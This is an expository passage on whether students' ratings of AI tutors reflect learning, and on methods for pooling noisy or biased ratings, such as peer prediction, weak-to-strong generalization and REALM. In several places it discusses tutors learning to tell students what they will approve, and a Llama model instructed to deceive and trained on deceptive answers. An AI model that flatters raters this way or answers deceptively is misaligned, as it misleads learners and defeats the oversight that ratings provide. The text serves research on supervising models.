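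Exams at the end of a course can also reward teaching whose benefits don't last. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and then requires them to take more advanced courses in the same area. This let Carrell and West follow an introductory professor's effect into later courses taught by other people.

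Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but their students then did worse than others in the advanced courses. Less experienced professors raised scores more in the introductory course, while more experienced ones prepared students better for the advanced courses. One explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam, while others taught the subject more deeply and got lower ratings as a result. *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan.

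Herbert Marsh, a psychologist who developed one of the best-known student evaluation questionnaires, has long argued in one defence of such evaluations that teaching has many dimensions, such as organisation, enthusiasm and rapport, and that no single exam captures them all. That is a good reason to keep asking students about those dimensions, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use an overall rating as a substitute for an exam.

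A better reply is that exam averages are a very noisy measure of teaching. In introductory courses at the academy, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors therefore accounted for about 0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent, of the variation in students' scores. If v is this share and a group has n students, the reliability of the group's average as a measure of its teacher is

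nv / (1 + (n − 1)v).

For a group of 20 students, teaching would account for about 0.05 of the variance in exam averages, and the rest would come from which students happened to be in the group and how they did on the day. Even if students judged teaching perfectly, apart from random error that gave their ratings a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between ratings and exam averages would be only √(0.05 × 0.8) = 0.2.

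So a correlation near zero doesn't show that students can't recognise good teaching, at least if teachers elsewhere differ as little as they did at the academy. They may differ more, because the academy gives every section the same syllabus. By the same calculation, Cohen's 0.43 looks too high to come from teaching alone, which fits Uttl's criticism. Noise explains Carrell and West's main result less well, because it normally weakens a relationship rather than reversing it.

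A course evaluation covers months with one teacher, while a student's rating of an AI tutor may cover only a paragraph she has just read. The rating is more specific, and grades don't influence it as they may influence an evaluation. But after giving it, she has to wait even longer to find out whether what she learned has lasted.

### What students think of AI tutors

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared students' impressions of AI help with their exam results. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths with a textbook alone, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer. They then took an exam without AI. The table shows scores relative to the textbook-only group, as reported in Straight Arrow News' *Is AI helping students learn*.

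| | Score in practice | Score in the exam | Students' own impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had learned less |
| Tutor giving hints | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better in the exam |

Both groups overestimated what the help had done for them. The students had done very well during practice, and they seem to have mistaken some of the chatbot's work for their own. The hints prevented the harm to learning but not the overconfidence. A developer relying on these impressions would be right to prefer the tutor with hints to the ordinary chatbot, but would also conclude, incorrectly, that it taught more than a textbook.

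*Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a Microsoft review of the evidence, describes similar findings. After working with a language model, students learning Python thought they were more skilled than their final assignments showed. In another experiment, where people had to improve a toy, those who found ChatGPT more useful overestimated the quality and originality of their work by more. This second finding is especially awkward for training on ratings, because higher ratings for usefulness went with worse judgement of the result. But the task was creative, and the participants weren't trying to learn a subject.

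Students' impressions and their results agreed much better in a Harvard physics course. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a study by Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who had both worked on the earlier comparison of active classes with lectures. They taught 194 students one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in an active class. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They also reported being more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

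Engagement and motivation are not quite the same as felt learning, so the study shows that students liked the more effective method, not that they knew how much they had learned. The tutor also had advantages that students would notice straight away. They could work at their own pace, and Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that the median student finished in 49 minutes, compared with about an hour in class.

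In the largest of these trials, learning improved but students' course evaluations barely changed. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and 7,200 students took part. They randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared each class with its results from earlier years. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised paper exams. Course evaluations changed by −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a developer who judged the tools by those evaluations would have had no reason to keep them.

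Students were much more positive when the researchers asked about the AI directly. About 16 times as many thought it had improved their experience as thought it had made it worse. This agrees with the exam results, but only 41% of the students answered the survey, and the classes without AI had no tools to rate. Even ratings this positive don't measure how much a tool taught, because students can be just as pleased with one that only saves them time.

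Students who could use AI in a class at the University of Massachusetts Amherst seem to have been happier without learning more. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes with the same lectures, assignments and exams. Only one class could use AI, with guidance. Its students were more satisfied, but their test scores were no different. With only two classes, other differences between them could have affected both results.

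Satisfaction can also fall while average results stay the same. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* reports on a trial in Turkey that gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant for preparing lessons and tests. Their students found classes less enjoyable and less interesting, but average achievement didn't change. Exam results did fall among the weaker teachers' students, so lower ratings were a sign of worse exam results in only some classrooms.

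### Harm that a tutor's ratings would miss

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland randomly gave some instructors' classes a study assistant based on GPT-4o and the instructors' materials. Playtech reports that among students taking the same courses, those with access had final grades 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Across the whole sample, the drop was 2.88 points and could be due to chance.

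Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account of the trial, gives no student ratings of the assistant, so it doesn't show whether students felt helped. But ratings could hardly have revealed the drop in grades, because the drop was an average over everyone with access, and most of them would have had nothing to rate. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those used it only once.

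The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggested that offering the assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable and to use other chatbots. Students with access also spent less time on the course materials and may have gone to office hours less often. If so, the assistant mainly affected what students did when they weren't using it. A student could get a good answer from it, rate it honestly, and still learn less over the semester because she had stopped talking to her instructor.

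The students who did use the assistant made 3,460 requests, of which 73.8% were for direct answers, explanations or solutions and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Ratings from such conversations would mainly measure how well the assistant provided answers.

Kobler and colleagues found almost no relationship between students' satisfaction with a chatbot and whether they used it to learn. They took 100 conversations in which students learning to write in English had rated ChatGPT's responses, and scored how far each student was exploring ideas rather than extracting answers. The correlation between this score and satisfaction was −0.02, and the correlations for their other measures of how students used the chatbot were weaker than 0.12. With 100 conversations, the study could have missed a modest relationship. The measures also describe how students behaved rather than what they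 learned, and a student who asks for a direct answer may still learn from it.

Experts can also misjudge how much a tutor teaches. In *StudentBench*, expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by AI models, and the researchers counted good teaching habits in the models' conversations with students. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced learning gains as large as those of human tutors. The researchers suspect that fast replies were part of the reason. In the quantitative sessions, faster replies went with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains. The researchers found no such links in the verbal sessions, and they didn't vary reply speed experimentally. Still, an expert can't tell from a lesson plan how much practice the student will get through.

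### When the two measures agree

Students' sense of having learned should be most accurate when they have just found out what they can do. Asher's participants had attempted three problems and learned whether they were right. How prepared they felt followed their success in practice more closely (0.34) than their rating of the feedback did (0.25). Similarly, Nelson and Dunlosky found in a 1991 memory experiment that people predict their recall of word pairs far better if they wait a little and then see only the first word, which makes them test themselves before predicting.

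Students have to make the attempt on their own. The Turkish students had practised a great deal, but with a chatbot's help, so they could learn little from their success about what they could do alone. Taking the exam didn't correct their impression either, because they reported it without knowing their marks.

The two measures can also agree because the method that teaches more happens to be more pleasant. This could explain the Harvard result with the AI tutor, and perhaps some of the ratings for Socratic tutoring. Ratings are useful in such cases, but a developer can't assume the agreement will last. If the next improvement requires more effort from students, as the active physics classes did, they may give higher ratings to the version that teaches them less.

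Students' ratings are less likely to match their learning when the learning is measured later. A student can notice that an explanation helped her solve the current problem, but the Air Force Academy's students could not know how an introductory course would affect them a year later.

Even weak agreement can be worth having if the developer only chooses among explanations that experts have checked. Suppose twelve correct explanations differ in how much they raise test scores, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average rating. If ratings and effects both follow a normal distribution, the highest of twelve ratings is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The expected improvement over picking an explanation at random is

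1.63 × 5 × ρ percentage points,

where ρ is the correlation, across explanations, between their ratings and how much they teach. Perfect agreement would gain about 8 points. A correlation of 0.3 would gain 2.4 points, which is good for something that costs almost nothing, and a correlation of −0.3 would lose as much.

Most of the experiments above compare two to four ways of teaching, far too few to estimate ρ. Multisection studies compare enough teachers, but their exam averages are too noisy. To estimate ρ for an AI tutor, a developer would have to assign dozens of explanations at random, collect a rating of each one, and test the students later without help.

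## Can pooling ratings or asking for confidence recover the right answer?

A single student's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, but a popular tutor can collect thousands of ratings. If students make unrelated mistakes, a developer can combine their ratings into strong evidence.

Suppose eleven students each judge whether the tutor's answer is right, and the developer accepts the majority's verdict. If each student judges correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least six of them are correct is

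Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), summed over k = 6 to 11, which is about 0.75.

With 101 such students, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. When each student is more likely to be wrong than right, adding students makes the majority less accurate. If each student is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

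Training on individual ratings already does much of this pooling, because the tutor's updates average over many ratings. As derived earlier, the direction of training depends on the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. Students who judge correctly 60% of the time approve 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of +0.2. Rewarding the majority verdict of eleven such students increases the difference to about +0.5. For students who judge correctly 40% of the time, the majority verdict changes the difference from −0.2 to about −0.5. A majority vote can therefore speed up training, but on any given question it pushes the tutor in the same direction as the individual ratings.

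### When most students make the same mistake

Students are usually better than chance on some questions and worse on others. Suppose each student in a class judges correctly 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but 30% of the time on the rest because of a shared misconception.

| Students voting | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
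|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

Adding students raises overall accuracy towards 80% but never beyond it, and the verdicts on the misleading questions become almost certainly wrong.

The votes don't reveal which questions are misleading, because the class splits 70 to 30 on both kinds. A check for independent errors could also miss the problem, because the correlation between any two students being right is only about 0.11 across all the questions.

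Experts can share a bias too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so it was reasonable for each to guess low. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person, so the shared knowledge outweighs what individuals noticed about the particular work.

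First-term statistics students also share a lot of background. They may all have heard in the same lecture that nominal variables have names as values, and most may conclude from this that the satisfaction survey is nominal. Collecting ratings from more of these students adds very little new evidence.

### Giving confident students more weight

Students who know the answer may be more confident in their ratings, so a developer could give confident students' ratings more weight. Confidence here means how likely a student says it is that she rated the tutor's answer correctly, not how likely she is to be able to solve such a problem herself now.

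If verdicts are independent and the two answers start out equally likely, the best weight for a student who is right with probability p is

log(p / (1 − p)).

This follows from Bayes' rule. Each independent verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, so the logarithms of those multipliers add up. A student who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One student of the first kind therefore outvotes five of the second, but not six.

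The weights are accurate only if raters are calibrated, meaning that they are right 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence, and likewise for every other level. If a student reports 90% but is right only 60% of the time, her vote counts more than five times as much as it should.

Weighting answers by confidence is poorly suited to beginners. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, and most questions are hard for a beginner. Asher Koriat found in 2008 that people's confidence is more closely related to an answer's popularity than to whether it is right. On questions that most people got wrong, those who gave the popular wrong answer were more confident than those who gave the right one. On such questions, weighting by confidence would strengthen a shared misconception. Persuasive explanations can make this worse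 by leaving students confident in an error.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence isn't enough to recover the right answer. Prelec and his co-authors asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people said yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. People who answered yes and people who answered no were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the majority's mistake about Philadelphia.

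They then constructed idealised versions of the two questions to prove that the problem is more general. In both versions, two thirds of people answer yes with a confidence of 2/3, one third answer no with a confidence of 5/6, and everyone reasons perfectly from what they know. The right answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia, so no formula that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The logarithmic weights, for instance, favour "no" both times, because for every three people the two yes votes total 1.39 and the single no vote counts 1.61.

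The two cases differ in the background evidence everyone started with, which favoured Philadelphia as the capital by 7 to 5 but was 2 to 1 against Columbia. Each person's stated confidence already includes that evidence, so adding up the confidences counts it once for each person, much as the art panel's vote did.

Confidence can still help on average. Prelec and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answers to 290 questions. Their results imply that weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

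### Rewarding honest confidence

A student might also exaggerate her confidence. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this, because it gives her the best expected score when she reports exactly what she believes. One such rule imposes a penalty of (1 − q)² if her verdict is right and q² if it is wrong, where q is her stated confidence. Suppose she privately thinks she has a 60% chance of being right. If she reports 60%, her expected penalty is

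0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If she reports 90%, it rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

As *Collective Revelation* points out, scoring rules depend on observing the true outcome. To calculate the penalty, the developer must already know whether the student's verdict was right, so they don't need her verdict on that question.

A developer could still use the rule on exercises with an answer key and hope that students stay calibrated on questions without one. This might reduce general overconfidence, but it would do much less about a particular misconception, because a student who is 90% sure that the survey is nominal has no reason to report any other confidence level.

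### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. It needs several raters per question and works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often she mistakes one answer for another.
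3. Recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The method can find a few careful students in a class where many others guess. But a shared misconception violates its two assumptions, that raters err independently given the true answer and that each rater's error rates are the same on every question.

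Suppose one student in the class from the table is always right. In a large class, the estimated truth matches the majority's verdict, so she appears to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones, which makes her seem 80% reliable. A typical student agrees with the majority 70% of the time and so seems 70% reliable. Under the logarithmic formula, the perfect student's vote counts only about 1.6 times as much as a typical student's, so the majority will still outvote her on nearly every misleading question.

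In Chew and colleagues' terms, the method corrects for a rater's lasting tendencies but not for an item that misleads everyone. A 2009 extension by Whitehill and others also models each item's difficulty. This doesn't solve the problem, because in their model a hard item can reduce a good rater to guessing but can't make her do worse than chance.

Ratings alone may not even show which side is right. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trained simulated robots on preference ratings from several raters, some of whom always preferred the worse behaviour. They gave each rater k a trust value α_k and extended the Bradley-Terry formula to

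P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α_k × (r(A) − r(B))).

The system follows the rater's choices when α_k is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. But changing the sign of every score r and every α_k leaves all the predicted choices the same, so the model fits the data equally well whether most raters are right and a few are reversed, or the other way round.

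Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. When this was true in their simulations, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. In a course unit where most students think that a variable whose values are words is always nominal, the same method could learn to reverse the ratings of the students who know that this is wrong.

### Asking students what their classmates will say

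People who know a surprising fact often know that others don't. Dražen Prelec used people's predictions about one another in the Bayesian truth serum, which he proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. The person's score has one part for the accuracy of the predictions and another for the answer itself, equal to

log(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share).

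An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Honest answers do best because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A student who believes the survey is nominal expects this answer to be more common than her classmates will predict, so she expects the highest score for giving it.

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't need an answer key, but it assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs and updates them correctly. It also rewards honest answers, and a student with a misconception can honestly give a wrong one. The serum might make her think harder before answering, but it can't teach her what she doesn't know.

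The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same predictions to choose an answer. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, rather than the most common one. On the Philadelphia question, people who wrongly said yes expected almost everyone to agree, and people who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, the actual share was lower, and the rule picked "no". In the idealised versions of the two questions, the predictions distinguish the cases that confidence could not.

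| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average predicted share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority, and on state capitals it made 48% fewer. On the art questions, it selected a high price when only about a quarter of the votes favoured one, which corrected much of the panel's caution.

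The rule was less effective on general knowledge, where it made 14% fewer errors. The respondents there came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their average prediction was close to an even split (between 40% and 60%) for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Such predictions contain little information, so the rule mostly picks the majority answer. Beginners may well make similar predictions, since they rarely know which mistakes are common.

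Suppose 70 out of 100 students call the satisfaction survey nominal and 30 call it ordinal. The table gives two invented sets of predictions.

| | The 30 know the common mistake | The 30 are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| "Nominal" voters predict this share for "nominal" | 90% | 65% |
| "Ordinal" voters predict this share for "nominal" | 80% | 35% |
| Average prediction | 87% | 56% |
| Actual share | 70% | 70% |
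| Surprisingly popular answer | Ordinal | Nominal |

In the second case, everyone assumes most classmates agree with them, so the rule confirms the misconception. The rule works only if a minority understand both the right answer and why others get it wrong. Such a minority is more likely in a class near the end of term, or one with some students retaking the course, than in a class in its first week.

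Prelec and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, their method finds the best answer given the respondents' combined evidence. If the tutor has taught the whole class a false rule, that answer may still be false.

### Predicting one answer from another

Asking students for predictions takes time, and free-form explanations don't fit neatly into a vote. Language models can handle both problems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had one model predict another participant's answer, first without help and then after reading the answer they wanted to score. The score was

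log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

Peer prediction assumes that someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict where others will make mistakes. If reading an explanation raises the probability of the other answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the explanation scores log(2.5), or about 0.92.

In their training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions in 85 subject areas, with one copy instructed to deceive. A model with only 135 million parameters made the predictions. The researchers took a version of Llama that they had already trained on 50,000 deceptive answers and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The result was worse when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly instead.

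Surprisingly, such a small model can help correct a much larger one. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak predictor depends more on what it reads because it can't solve the question alone. A misleading answer then hurts its predictions more and so gets a lower score.

The results still depend on who is in the group. In a test with four participants and a larger predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller predictor performed better. The method also worked better in some subjects than others. The correlation between a subject's average score and the participants' accuracy in it was 0.80 for mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was about 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and his co-authors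 suggest choosing the predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some verification.

If the participants were beginners, an explanation that a variable is nominal because its values are words could score well by helping the predictor guess what their classmates wrote. Using several AI tutors instead of students removes this problem only if the tutors make different mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same ones, as GPT-5.1's identical wrong answers in Deutsch and Oca's test showed.

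### Can a tutor outgrow its labels?

A capable tutor may not need perfectly accurate ratings, because it has already learned most of the material in an introductory course. The ratings might only have to indicate that students want correct explanations, and the tutor could use what it has learned to provide them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this at OpenAI. They trained small models on a task, used them to label new examples, and trained much larger models on those imperfect labels. They then measured

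(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model trained on weak labels has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the task closest to learner ratings, strong models usually recovered only about 10%. The experiment, from 2023, trained reward models but didn't train a chatbot against them.

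Burns and colleagues also found that the strong models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying and raised recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%, but no method worked well in every setting.

How much a model copies errors in its training labels depends on how those errors are distributed. Suppose a question has four possible answers and only 40% of the labels are right. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% of the labels, so the right answer is still the most common. If all the mistakes fall on the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60%, and a model that fits the labels will choose it.

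Random errors also don't carry over to other questions. A model can't predict them from the wording, so it has to memorise each one, and their effects on the rest of what it learns tend to cancel out. By contrast, the mistaken rule "words mean nominal" is simple and predicts the labels on hundreds of questions, including new ones, so each example of the mistake reinforces the others.

Burns and his co-authors compared the two kinds of error with the number of mistakes held equal. When they flipped labels at random, the strong model became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a weak model that the strong one could imitate exactly, the strong model improved on its labels very little. In another test, they added the weak model's opinion to each question ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect"), and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost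 nothing. This should worry developers of AI tutors, because students often state their opinions in the conversation, which makes it easy to predict what they will approve.

These models had learned a great deal before they were trained on the weak labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, instead trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model showed no preference for the truth, giving the right solution about 49% after adjusting for the length of the solutions.

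When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended on how common they were. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. In one other experiment, though, models slightly favoured the truth over a single false rule. Krestnikov's results still suggest that a model has little protection against a common, consistent mistake unless it has already learned the right answer.

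Prior knowledge seems to have made a large difference in Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*. REALM trains a language model and estimates each rater's reliability at the same time. It treats the label that rater i gives to question Q as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β_i × P_model(label | Q) + (1 − β_i) / K,

where β_i is the rater's estimated reliability and K is the number of possible answers. A label from someone with a low β_i hardly affects the model. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, REALM works even if each question has only one label.

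With one crowd worker's label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy at identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training on the same labels. The researchers had deliberately mixed the most and least reliable workers. REALM made almost no difference on another dataset whose raters were about equally reliable, and a class of beginners may be more like those raters.

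The most striking result came from two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, with three simulated raters. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 37% of the labels were correct. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with true labels.

The labels alone can't explain this, since they fit better with the two bad raters being right. The model, Flan-T5, had already trained on many question-answering tasks, and its existing knowledge presumably led it to favour the good rater. When the reliability estimates adjusted too slowly in a smaller version of the model, accuracy fell to 41%, because the model had learned the errors before it could discount them.

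The good rater in REALM was reliable on every kind of question. When students share a misconception, hardly any of them are reliable on the misleading questions, so REALM has few good raters to favour. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated consistent errors, but each rater's errors followed a different pattern. REALM also assigns each rater a single reliability for all the questions in a task, and it needs a fixed list of answers, so it can handle "nominal or ordinal" answers but not free-form explanations.

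A strong tutor has an advantage over a class of beginners because it can already recognize that the satisfaction survey is ordinal. But it has also learned the misconception, which is common in textbooks and online discussions. If ratings reward "nominal", it can learn to tell beginners what they expect to hear without losing its knowledge of statistics. Burns and his co-authors raise a similar concern, that very capable models may be especially good at imitating human mistakes.

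An expert can find shared misconceptions by checking a random sample of the class's majority verdicts. In the class from the table, 100 checks would find about 20 wrong verdicts. Many of them would probably come from the same few false rules, so the developer could use an answer key instead of ratings for every question those rules apply to.
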